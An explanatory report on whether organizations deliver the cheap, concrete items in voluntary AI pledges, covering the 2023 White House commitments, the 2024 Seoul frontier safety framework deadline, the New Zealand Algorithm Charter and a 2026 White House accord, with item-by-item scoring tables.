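# Do organizations deliver the cheapest concrete items in their voluntary AI pledges?

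## What voluntary AI pledges promise, and which items are cheap to deliver

A voluntary AI pledge is an organization's public promise about how it will develop or use artificial intelligence. No law requires the promise, and there is no set penalty for breaking it. Most pledges contain several items, which are the separate things a signatory says it will do, and some items can demand much more than others in the same pledge.

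Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds set in advance. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, contains both promises. A small team can write a framework, and anyone can check online whether it has been published by the deadline. A company that stopped a model might lose its place in the market. Outsiders would also struggle to tell when a company should stop, because the company sets the thresholds and does most of the measuring.

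### Who makes the pledges

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have made the pledges that draw the most attention. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments, ranging from safety testing to labelling AI-made images, from seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies originally signed the later Seoul commitments, and four more have since joined, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

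The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee everyone else. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the pact "morally binding" and observes that it formalizes self-regulation. The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them: a safety team, an auditor and an announced roadmap for technical controls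 by December 31, then minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027.

Other corporations mostly publish AI principles, which are short statements of values such as fairness or accountability that a firm writes for itself and can revise at will. The division between these corporations and the frontier companies isn't sharp, because Adobe, IBM and Salesforce signed the 2023 White House commitments alongside OpenAI. One of those commitments concerns protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues point out that this commitment is a poor fit for a company that largely does not develop models.

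Under the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), agencies commit to explain how algorithms inform their decisions about citizens, consult the people affected and give the public someone to contact.

### Cheap, concrete and checkable

People tend to conflate three properties when they call a promise "easy". An item is *cheap* if it needs little money, staff time or new technology and gives away little of commercial value. It is *concrete* if it names a particular act or product, so that two readers would agree on what counts as having done it. It is *checkable* if an outsider can tell from public evidence whether it was done. An item is *hard* if it is costly, restricts the business or can be verified only from inside the organization, so even an inexpensive item is hard if outsiders can't verify it.

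Pledge items are often not cheap to deliver, concrete and publicly checkable all at once. In 2023 the White House signatories committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is easy to claim but hardly concrete. A new reporting line or a bigger budget might satisfy it, or perhaps what the company was already doing. Restricting who can reach the model weights is concrete, but outsiders cannot see whether a company has done it. A public tool that recognizes a company's own AI-generated images is concrete and checkable, but engineers have to build and maintain it.

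The table lists ten pledge items, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The wording comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Seoul text, the New Zealand charter and, for the 2026 accord, the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The cost ratings are judgements, since the pledges include no cost figures.

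| Item, in the words of the pledge | Pledge | Due date | Cost | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nominating a point of contact for public inquiries about algorithms" | New Zealand, 2020 | None | Very low | Yes, by looking for the contact |
| "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards | White House, 2023 | None | Low | Yes, from membership lists |
| "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs" (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) | White House, 2023 | None | Low, if a program exists | Yes, from the program's rules |
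| "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Seoul, 2024 | Paris summit, February 2025 | Low | Yes |
| "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | White House, 2023 | Each release, with no set day | Low to moderate | Yes, if everyone agrees the model is in scope |
| "Regularly peer reviewing algorithms to assess for unintended consequences" | New Zealand, 2020 | None | Moderate | Only if the agency publishes the reviews |
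| "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | White House accord, 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Moderate | The hiring, if the company names the auditor; the work, no |
| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | White House, 2023 | None | Moderate | No |
| "develop tools or APIs" that identify content from the company's own system | White House, 2023 | None | High | Yes, if the tool is public |
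| "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep risks below thresholds | Seoul, 2024 | Whenever a model reaches that point | Very high | No |

Only two of the ten items have a calendar date. If an item has no due date, a signatory can describe it as work in progress for years and never be late.

Hedged wording also weakens pledges to deliver cheap, concrete items. The New Zealand charter lists plain-English documentation of an algorithm among the things that transparency "may include", so an agency that skips it has not clearly broken its word. In December 2026 the companies in the White House accord said they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review their compliance. Such a meeting costs almost nothing, but a company that aims to hold one and does not has still, strictly speaking, kept the promise.

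### Why a cheap item can turn out dear

Some items look easier to deliver from outside than they do to the staff responsible for them, partly because of legal exposure. A safety framework takes little work to write, but Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require frontier developers to publish one and then follow it. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records changes to AI companies' safety policies. xAI's framework (2025), last updated on December 30, 2025, two days before the Californian law took effect, states that it complies with that law. When the law requires a developer to follow its framework, a specific sentence in it can become a legal duty, so lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones. Anthropic dealt with this by writing a second,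 less detailed document to satisfy the law and keeping its detailed policy voluntary. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size, so the fine alone probably does not explain the caution.

Security is a better excuse for not disclosing at least some items. A company that describes exactly how it guards its model weights also informs anyone who wants to steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this as a possible reason for nondisclosure and add that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government or other firms. The Seoul signatories exempted from their promise of transparency any disclosures that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Anthropic (2026) says it may redact parts of its risk reports for reasons of legal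 compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy.

Wang and colleagues used disclosure-based scoring, which counts only published evidence and treats silence as a miss. By this measure, the average company had evidence for a little over half of what it had promised. The method is fair for items that consist of publishing something. For items that a company could carry out in private, a low score may reflect secrecy as much as neglect, because a company with a good reason for silence looks the same from outside as one that has done nothing.

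Some items also require sign-off. The New Zealand charter ends with spaces for three signatures: the chief executive, the chief privacy officer and the senior manager responsible for algorithms. Getting three busy people to agree takes some effort, but not much. A test report that must be published with a new model is harder to deliver, because the testers have to finish and the lawyers and security staff have to approve the text by launch day. A delay by any of them holds up either the launch or the report. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, suggest that companies could require board approval before they deploy models above a certain level of capability, and call this kind of commitment relatively low-cost. It takes little money, but it lets the board restrict the business by refusing a launch, so a company may consider it a more burdensome commitment.

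Outsiders most easily overlook the work an organization must do to find out what it does itself. An agency can name a contact person in an afternoon, but before it can explain its algorithms it has to know which ones it has. The New Zealand Government deliberately left "algorithm" without a technical definition, so the term can cover anything from a simple regression or decision tree to a neural network. Each signatory rates its algorithms by how likely they are to do unintended harm and how bad the harm would be. The charter "must" apply where the risk is high, "should" apply where it is moderate and "could" apply where it is low. Its drafters conceded that agencies could not apply it to every business rule. The rating saves work later, but someone still has to ask each department which algorithms it uses. The rating also lets each agency decide how much of the charter binds it, and an outsider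 who finds no entry for an algorithm cannot tell whether the agency rated it low or never looked for it.

### Five ways an item can end

A signatory may deliver an item *on time*. The version history in METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023 and the second to October 2024. Anthropic had therefore met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 before the summit took place. On-time delivery does not prove that a pledge changed anything, because companies can promise what they have already done.

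Organizations may deliver a promised item late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025. Three weeks later, it published the model card, the document that reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that sixty British lawmakers called the delay a failure to honour the Seoul commitments, while Google DeepMind maintained that it was fulfilling them. Both positions had some basis. The Seoul text sets no deadline in days, and Google had described the release as a "preview". In their letter, the lawmakers therefore asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model.

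An item is delivered *in form only* when a document exists but does not do what the signatory promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have delivered what. It describes IBM's document as a summary of existing governance practices instead of a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's as a framework for AI that runs on devices. A company's outcome can also change over time. Gallagher describes xAI's draft of February 2025 as largely placeholders and dates the fuller version to August, six months past the deadline. Someone has to read the document to identify these cases, because a tracker that only tests whether a link works will record them as successes.

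An item can also be *not delivered*. In December 2025, the METR list still had six Seoul signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Any such entry needs a date, because the missing document may be published soon afterwards. It also requires a decision about whether the pledge covers the model in question. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". The July 2023 White House text covers only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that releases a slightly weaker model can argue that it never had to publish a report.

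A signatory can also rewrite a promise before it falls due. Anthropic's policy used to imply that the company would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, explaining that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, said the old one had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Any conditional promise has this weakness if the signatory decides whether the condition has been met. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They note that the earlier policy already had an escape clause and that Anthropic kept its existing protections, and they argue that an honest revision is better than a promise nobody means to keep.

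The Seoul signatories had reserved the right to change their approaches if they gave public reasons. Anthropic did so, which means its change was not a straightforward breach. But a tracker has to keep old versions of the company's policy to detect the change, because comparing the company's conduct only with its current policy would show nothing wrong.

Hard items would matter most in an emergency, but outsiders can seldom see whether a signatory is keeping them, and some will never be tested. Cheap items leave a better record of whether signatories deliver. Failure to deliver one may be a sign that the organization does not take the rest of its pledge seriously either. It may also mean that nobody was in charge of the item, that the wording was too loose to act on, or that the item was never as cheap as it looked.

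## The 2023 White House commitments, scored item by item

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all sixteen signatories. The results show which low-effort items companies delivered, as well as how each company did overall. They can't show whether any company was late, because the pledge set no calendar dates and the study records only whether a company had published evidence by December 31, 2024, not when it delivered each item.

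### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The White House text mixes specific actions with general remarks about why they matter, and it sets no standard for when a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the commitments into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions that an auditor can score, and took the wording of each from the pledge. The four indicators for the seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, ask whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators, more than any other, and the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two.

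The researchers scored sixteen companies on thirty indicators, which made 480 pairs of company and indicator. For each pair they looked only at what the company had published, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards, terms of use and the rules of bug bounty programs. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They first collected the main documents by hand. Then, for every pair, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about what the company had done since the beginning of 2023, and read the documents it linked to. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company by its flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Phi-4 for Microsoft.

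A pair scored 1 if the documents showed that the company had met the indicator, and 0 if they did not or if the search found nothing. Two of the four authors scored every pair independently and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed. They also refined the criteria as they went, partly in response to these disagreements.

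Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is generous. If each scorer gave a 1 about half the time, they would have agreed on about half the pairs by chance, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The scorers settled about seven of the average company's thirty scores by discussion. Since each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, small differences between companies mean very little.

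### Frontier companies scored highest

The table uses the company scores from the version of the paper published in the conference proceedings. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83.3% |
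| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43.3% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% |
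| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

The six forum members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than the September group, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. Apple signed last and had only about five months before the cut-off.

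Comparing companies by forum membership is almost the same as comparing them by signing date, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored no better than the weakest companies in the September group. Both groups had at least fifteen months to publish something, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Forum members probably also employ more people to write the kind of document the study counts.

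Forum membership earned all six members two points, one for sharing safety information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks. Without these two indicators, the gap between members and other companies is still about 30 percentage points, so the scoring rules account for only a little of it.

The average score across all sixteen companies ranges from 52% to 54%, depending on which version and part of Wang and colleagues' paper is used. The long version, which includes appendices, gives 52% in the abstract and 52.3% in the results. The proceedings version gives 54% and 53.3%, though the abstract on the conference's web page still gives 52%. The scores in the table average 52.5%. Adding up each company's points in the long version's appendix gives 255 out of 480, or 53.1%.

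The figures for the security of model weights differ more. All three abstracts have 17%, and the long version has 16.7% in its results, but the results in the proceedings have 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir. According to the appendix, the scorers gave it all three points on this commitment by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. The total is 11 out of 48 (22.9%) with those points and 8 out of 48 (16.7%) without them. The proceedings version uses the higher figure but still lists Palantir among eleven companies with 0%. The default points also affect Palantir's overall score, which is 36.7% in the table but would be 46.7% if they counted.

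None of these errors changes the ranking much, but anyone who quotes an average from this study should name the version. A difference of one or two points between averages comes from bookkeeping errors.

### Why some cheap items are universal and others rare

The next table covers the cheap items. All counts come from the company-by-company appendix by Wang and colleagues, with a cut-off of December 31, 2024.

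| Cheap item | Companies with public evidence | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Benchmark results in a technical report |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 of 16 | Membership of one consortium |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 | Terms of use or an acceptable use policy |
| Report appropriate uses | 12 of 16 | Model card |
| Report limitations | 12 of 16 | Model card |
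| Reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems | 8 of 16 | Rules of a bug bounty program |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | None accepted |

Companies report what their models can do because this helps sell the models. Even Apple, which received only four points in total, received the point for reporting capabilities.

Companies also have their own reasons to list forbidden uses. IBM earned its point from its service descriptions, Inflection from its terms of service, Nvidia from a model license and Palantir from its terms and conditions. Lawyers write such documents to protect the company, so most of them would probably exist without the commitments. Describing appropriate uses takes no more effort but offers less legal protection, and fewer companies did it. OpenAI, the top scorer, received the point for forbidden uses but not the one for appropriate uses.

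All sixteen companies received the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set up. A company could earn this point by joining, even if it contributed nothing. Wang and colleagues did not give members an automatic point for sharing information on risks, because they found no sign that the consortium handled sensitive information of that kind. Only seven companies received the point for sharing information.

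Companies averaged 34.4% on the bug bounty commitment, and eight scored 0%. A bounty is easy to announce and cheap to set up, but someone has to read the reports, decide which flaws are real and pay for them. The company is also inviting strangers to look for embarrassing faults. Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising, since a company that wants reports has good reason to advertise its program. They cite Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that company policies discourage outside researchers, partly because the researchers fear legal action.

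Cost is a weak excuse for some of the eight, because Apple, Cohere, Palantir and Salesforce already ran bug bounty programs. Apple had extended its program to the computing system that handles its AI requests, but not to the AI itself. Salesforce reported a bounty against "AI-powered cyber threats" but did not specify that its own AI systems were in scope. For these companies, most of the remaining work was adding a sentence to the program's rules, plus the expense of handling any reports that followed. Cohere may already have been doing the work, but its program was invitation-only and the scorers found too little information to judge it.

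The 34.4% figure also understates what companies did. In the pledge, they promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these alternatives as separate indicators. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta extended existing programs and each received one point out of two. Inflection started a pilot bounty but lost a point because it had no earlier program to extend. If either route is enough, as the pledge allows, eight of the sixteen companies delivered the item.

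No company received the point for helping citizens understand AI, but eight received the point for training students and workers. Amazon, for example, launched free courses meant to reach two million people. Training creates future users and customers, whereas publicly explaining what AI does badly brings in no business, and a company may have no one responsible for doing it.

Still, the criterion was strict. An initiative had to be lasting, teach people rather than consult them, and cover the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had started a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI got no point for it because the companies said the fund would improve understanding of AI's capabilities but didn't mention its nature, limitations or impact. Anthropic had asked 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system,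 which the scorers regarded as consultation. A more lenient scorer could have given the point to two or three companies.

Companies delivered the cheap items most reliably when they already had a commercial or legal reason to, so the pledge may have added little. Some of the evidence is older than the pledge. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a 2019 task force document, and Meta's points for work on climate change and education are based on pages from 2022. Finding out whether the pledge changed anyone's conduct would have required scoring the companies before they signed.

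### Silence, free points and vague wording

Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they disclosed, which is a strict test because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, contains a general promise to publish. Seven of the thirty indicators cover that commitment, and a company that discloses nothing on them has broken its promise. The companies earned 72 of 112 possible points (64%) on those seven indicators and 50% on the other twenty-three, most of which a company could meet in private.

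Companies have a better reason to stay silent about how they protect model weights than about any other commitment. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis of the 2023 pledge by the AI policy research organization GovAI, reports that senior US officials had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading models. The government had already briefed leading AI companies on cybersecurity. Exchanges like these leave little for a scorer to find online. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with government, because both had public agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

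Wang and colleagues respond to this case for silence by noting that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so others could publish more than they do. Their response is convincing for the simplest facts, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Anthropic received a point because its published policy indicated that it had one, and a thief learns almost nothing from that. Companies can reasonably withhold the details of such a program for security, but that is a poor reason not to confirm that it exists.

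Other scores are too generous. The commitment on watermarking and provenance, which covers ways of marking or tracing AI-made images and sound, had the highest average score, 92.2%. Eight companies received all four of its points because their flagship models make neither images nor audio. Those four points are worth 13.3% of the total, the same as Apple's overall score. Apple makes AI images and had said it would label them, but it received no points for this commitment because the scorers found no evidence that it had done so.

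It would have been better to leave out items that did not apply to a company. On that basis, the scores in the appendix total 219 out of 444 points, or 49%, instead of 53%. Individual companies' scores change more. Inflection's falls from 36.7% to 27% because four of its eleven points were for items that did not apply to it.

The scorers also applied the default points unevenly. They excused Palantir but not Scale AI from the commitment on model weights, although Scale AI's flagship product, Donovan, was a system for planning military and intelligence operations. Stability AI, which releases its model weights openly, also received 0% for protecting them. A company that plans to publish its weights still has to guard them until release, but it has far less to protect than OpenAI does.

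The promise about trust and safety teams was hard to score because its wording was vague. The researchers looked for a named team with enough resources or authority. Google passed because its team reviewed products before launch, and Inflection passed because its team could block malicious users. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee and Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but neither company received the point. OpenAI missed it because it had not mentioned a trust and safety team. The result, 2 of 16 companies passing, may therefore reflect team names as much as the teams' authority.

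The threshold was lower for protecting children. Meta received the point for working with Thorn, a child-safety organization, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues explain that they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They admit that this makes them doubt whether such broad commitments mean anything, and they recommend more precise wording, among other changes.

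Similar statements could also receive different scores. Cohere wrote that only authorized employees who needed access for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. It got no point for limiting access to model weights, because cloud infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google got the point because, according to the appendix, it limits access to necessary personnel, but that explanation doesn't mention weights either. Google's documents may contain more than this summary, but a company reading the two entries would struggle to work out what to publish.

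The text the later signatories signed gives them a further defence. The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) adds that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". It also covers models more powerful than the company's own best, instead of those beyond the whole industry's frontier. The change brought in firms such as Salesforce that were never likely to build the world's strongest model. But it also gave them grounds to argue that they owed less than OpenAI, though nobody wrote down how much less. Wang and colleagues applied the same thirty indicators to every company, which makes the scores comparable but treats some companies harshly.

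### What reporters found after one year

For an MIT Technology Review article on the pledge's first anniversary, in July 2024, Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of progress on red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave), watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and public reporting.

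Heikkilä and Wang and colleagues largely agree, which is reassuring because Heikkilä relied on companies' answers and comments from outside experts, while Wang and colleagues relied on published documents. The apparent exception is public reporting, which scored 64% in the later study, a figure raised by the easy items. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations that met the criterion, which required tests for severe risks and not only for bias or offensive language. Five published adversarial testing results.

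Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from the same month, is harsher. It draws on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for the website AI Lab Watch and thought that most were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programs that met the commitment's wording but excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anyone who thought the item was about unsafe behaviour would say these programs met it in form only. All three companies received points for their bounties in the later study.

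The two accounts contradict each other on OpenAI, although anyone can read the rules of its bug bounty program. Stein-Perlman found that the bounty excluded issues with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points, one of them for having "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". A later rule change cannot explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues cite the program's 2023 announcement as evidence. Either they misread the announcement or they and Stein-Perlman mean different things by "model issues".

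The accounts are consistent on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, which the companies pledged to test for. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. In the later study, only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of covering every risk on the White House's list.

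Press reports can also reveal failures that a company would never publish. Transformer cites a Washington Post article reporting that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week, and a whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI still received all three points for red-teaming, based on its own documents about red-teaming and the o1 model. Scoring based on disclosure can therefore overrate a company as well as underrate it, because a firm that describes a good process gets the points even if it rushes that process under pressure.

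Wang and colleagues list eight companies that had published material about how they were meeting the commitments, and single out Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to something it has done. They disputed other claims, including Meta's that it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. In a broader defence quoted by Transformer, Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers in the United States and abroad. That may well be true, but a claim about influence doesn't help establish whether a company delivered a particular item.

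### The pledge after the change of government

The scores don't cover anything companies did under the Trump administration, because the cut-off came three weeks before Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments. A president could not have revoked them in the same way, because the companies had made them.

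In the July version, published by the White House, the companies say they "intend" to keep to the commitments until regulations on much the same subjects take over. The September version has the same sentence. The government presented the pledge as a stopgap. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House announcement of the second group of signatories, described it as a way for companies to take steps while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action".

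Under that rule, a change of president does not release any company from its pledge. But the sentence does not specify whose regulations count, so a company that must now publish a safety framework under California's SB 53 could argue that part of its pledge has lapsed. The verb "intend" also weakens the pledge, because a company can change its intentions without telling anyone.

Pressure on the companies could ease without the new government cancelling anything. When the companies signed, the White House promised that the Biden administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". That administration left office without ever creating a mechanism to monitor them. A signatory could therefore have excluded AI systems from its bug bounty in 2025 without withdrawing from the pledge, and only someone who rechecked the program's rules would have noticed.

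## Publishing a safety framework by a deadline

Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul pledge had a deadline. Its sixteen original signatories agreed to show that they were developing AI responsibly by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks". The deadline was "the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

### What the framework had to contain

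The pledge, in the copy that AGORA archived, has eight numbered paragraphs. The last one mentions in passing that the first six describe the framework, so each company owed a document in which it would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples
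- explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights
- lay down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model at all
- keep investing in its ability to do all this
- assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to carry it out

In the other two paragraphs, the companies promise to be open about how they implement the framework and to explain what role, if any, outsiders play. A note at the end sets a standard for the thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A month before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the aim as getting companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and plan how to respond if a model crossed one.

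So companies had the same deadline for an easy task, putting a document online, and a much harder one, deciding in advance which test result would make them hold back a product.

### Who delivered by February 2025

The four companies that joined after Seoul were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government last added names to its official page on February 7, 2025, three days before the summit.

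The table covers all twenty signatories and draws mainly on successive lists by METR. "By March 2025" means that METR included the document in its survey that month, though the company may have published it much earlier. For most of the companies that published nothing, the latest check comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026). An asterisk marks the four later signatories.

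| Signatory | What it published | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | On time |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | By August 2024 | On time |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | By August 2024 | On time |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | On time |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | On time |
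| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | On time |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | On time |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | On time |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | On time |
| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Probably on time |
| Nvidia* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Probably on time |
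| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 10, 2025; final version August 20, 2025 | Late |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | By December 2025 | In form only |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI | By December 2025 | In form only |
| Mistral AI | Nothing | None by June 2026 | Not delivered |
| Zhipu AI | Nothing | None by June 2026 | Not delivered |
| Inflection AI | Nothing | None by March 2026 | Not delivered |
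| Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing | None by March 2026 | Not delivered |
| 01.AI* | Nothing | None by March 2026 | Not delivered |
| MiniMax* | Nothing | None by March 2026 | Not delivered |

By this count, eleven of the twenty signatories met the deadline, one was late, two delivered in form only and six delivered nothing. Of the sixteen that signed in Seoul, nine met the deadline, one was late, two delivered in form only and four delivered nothing.

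Anthropic, OpenAI and Google most clearly met the deadline, because METR had already described their policies in August 2024. For the other eight, the evidence is a list from March, so they may have published a few weeks late. On February 19, nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) announced grades for the original sixteen signatories and gave six of them an F. Counting IBM and Samsung, six of the sixteen have never published a framework for severe risks. Those six probably received the F's, which would mean the other ten had published something by then. The timing is less certain for Magic and Nvidia, which the Midas Project did not grade.

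The deadline seems to have had some effect. In August 2024 only three of the original signatories had a detailed policy, and by March 2025 ten had one, counting xAI's draft. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit. Companies that already had a policy could point to it. In a statement for the summit, OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had published after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. OpenAI (2025) also issued a progress report on its voluntary commitments three days before the deadline.

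Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, records no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). METR's total was still twelve when it last revised its survey in December 2025. xAI is therefore the most recent signatory known to have published a framework.

### How xAI missed its own date

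xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened. In it, xAI (2025) said that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every model it had released or was building. It also promised an updated version within three months. xAI posted a second copy on February 20, 2025, with the same limit and the same promise.

xAI had not published a new version by May 10, three months after the first draft, and the Midas Project noticed. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the failure on May 14. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report on the missed deadline, which gives the draft's length as eight pages. xAI dated the finished framework August 20, 2025, which was 102 days after May 10, so it missed the deadline even if the three months ran from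 the second copy.

The table lists xAI as late because its February draft covered no existing model, and so did not show how the company manages the risks of its models. A tracker could still reasonably have scored xAI as on time. METR included the draft in its March survey, labelled as a draft, and Stelling and colleagues later counted xAI among the companies that fulfilled the promise to publish.

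Stelling and colleagues found that, despite the extra time, xAI's final framework was weaker in several places than the February version. In February xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may notify" them.

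xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. In July, between the two versions, it had released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI might answer that the draft never applied to Grok 4, if the model was already in development in February. Even so, a company that publishes late can look at its newest model's test results before it commits itself to a limit.

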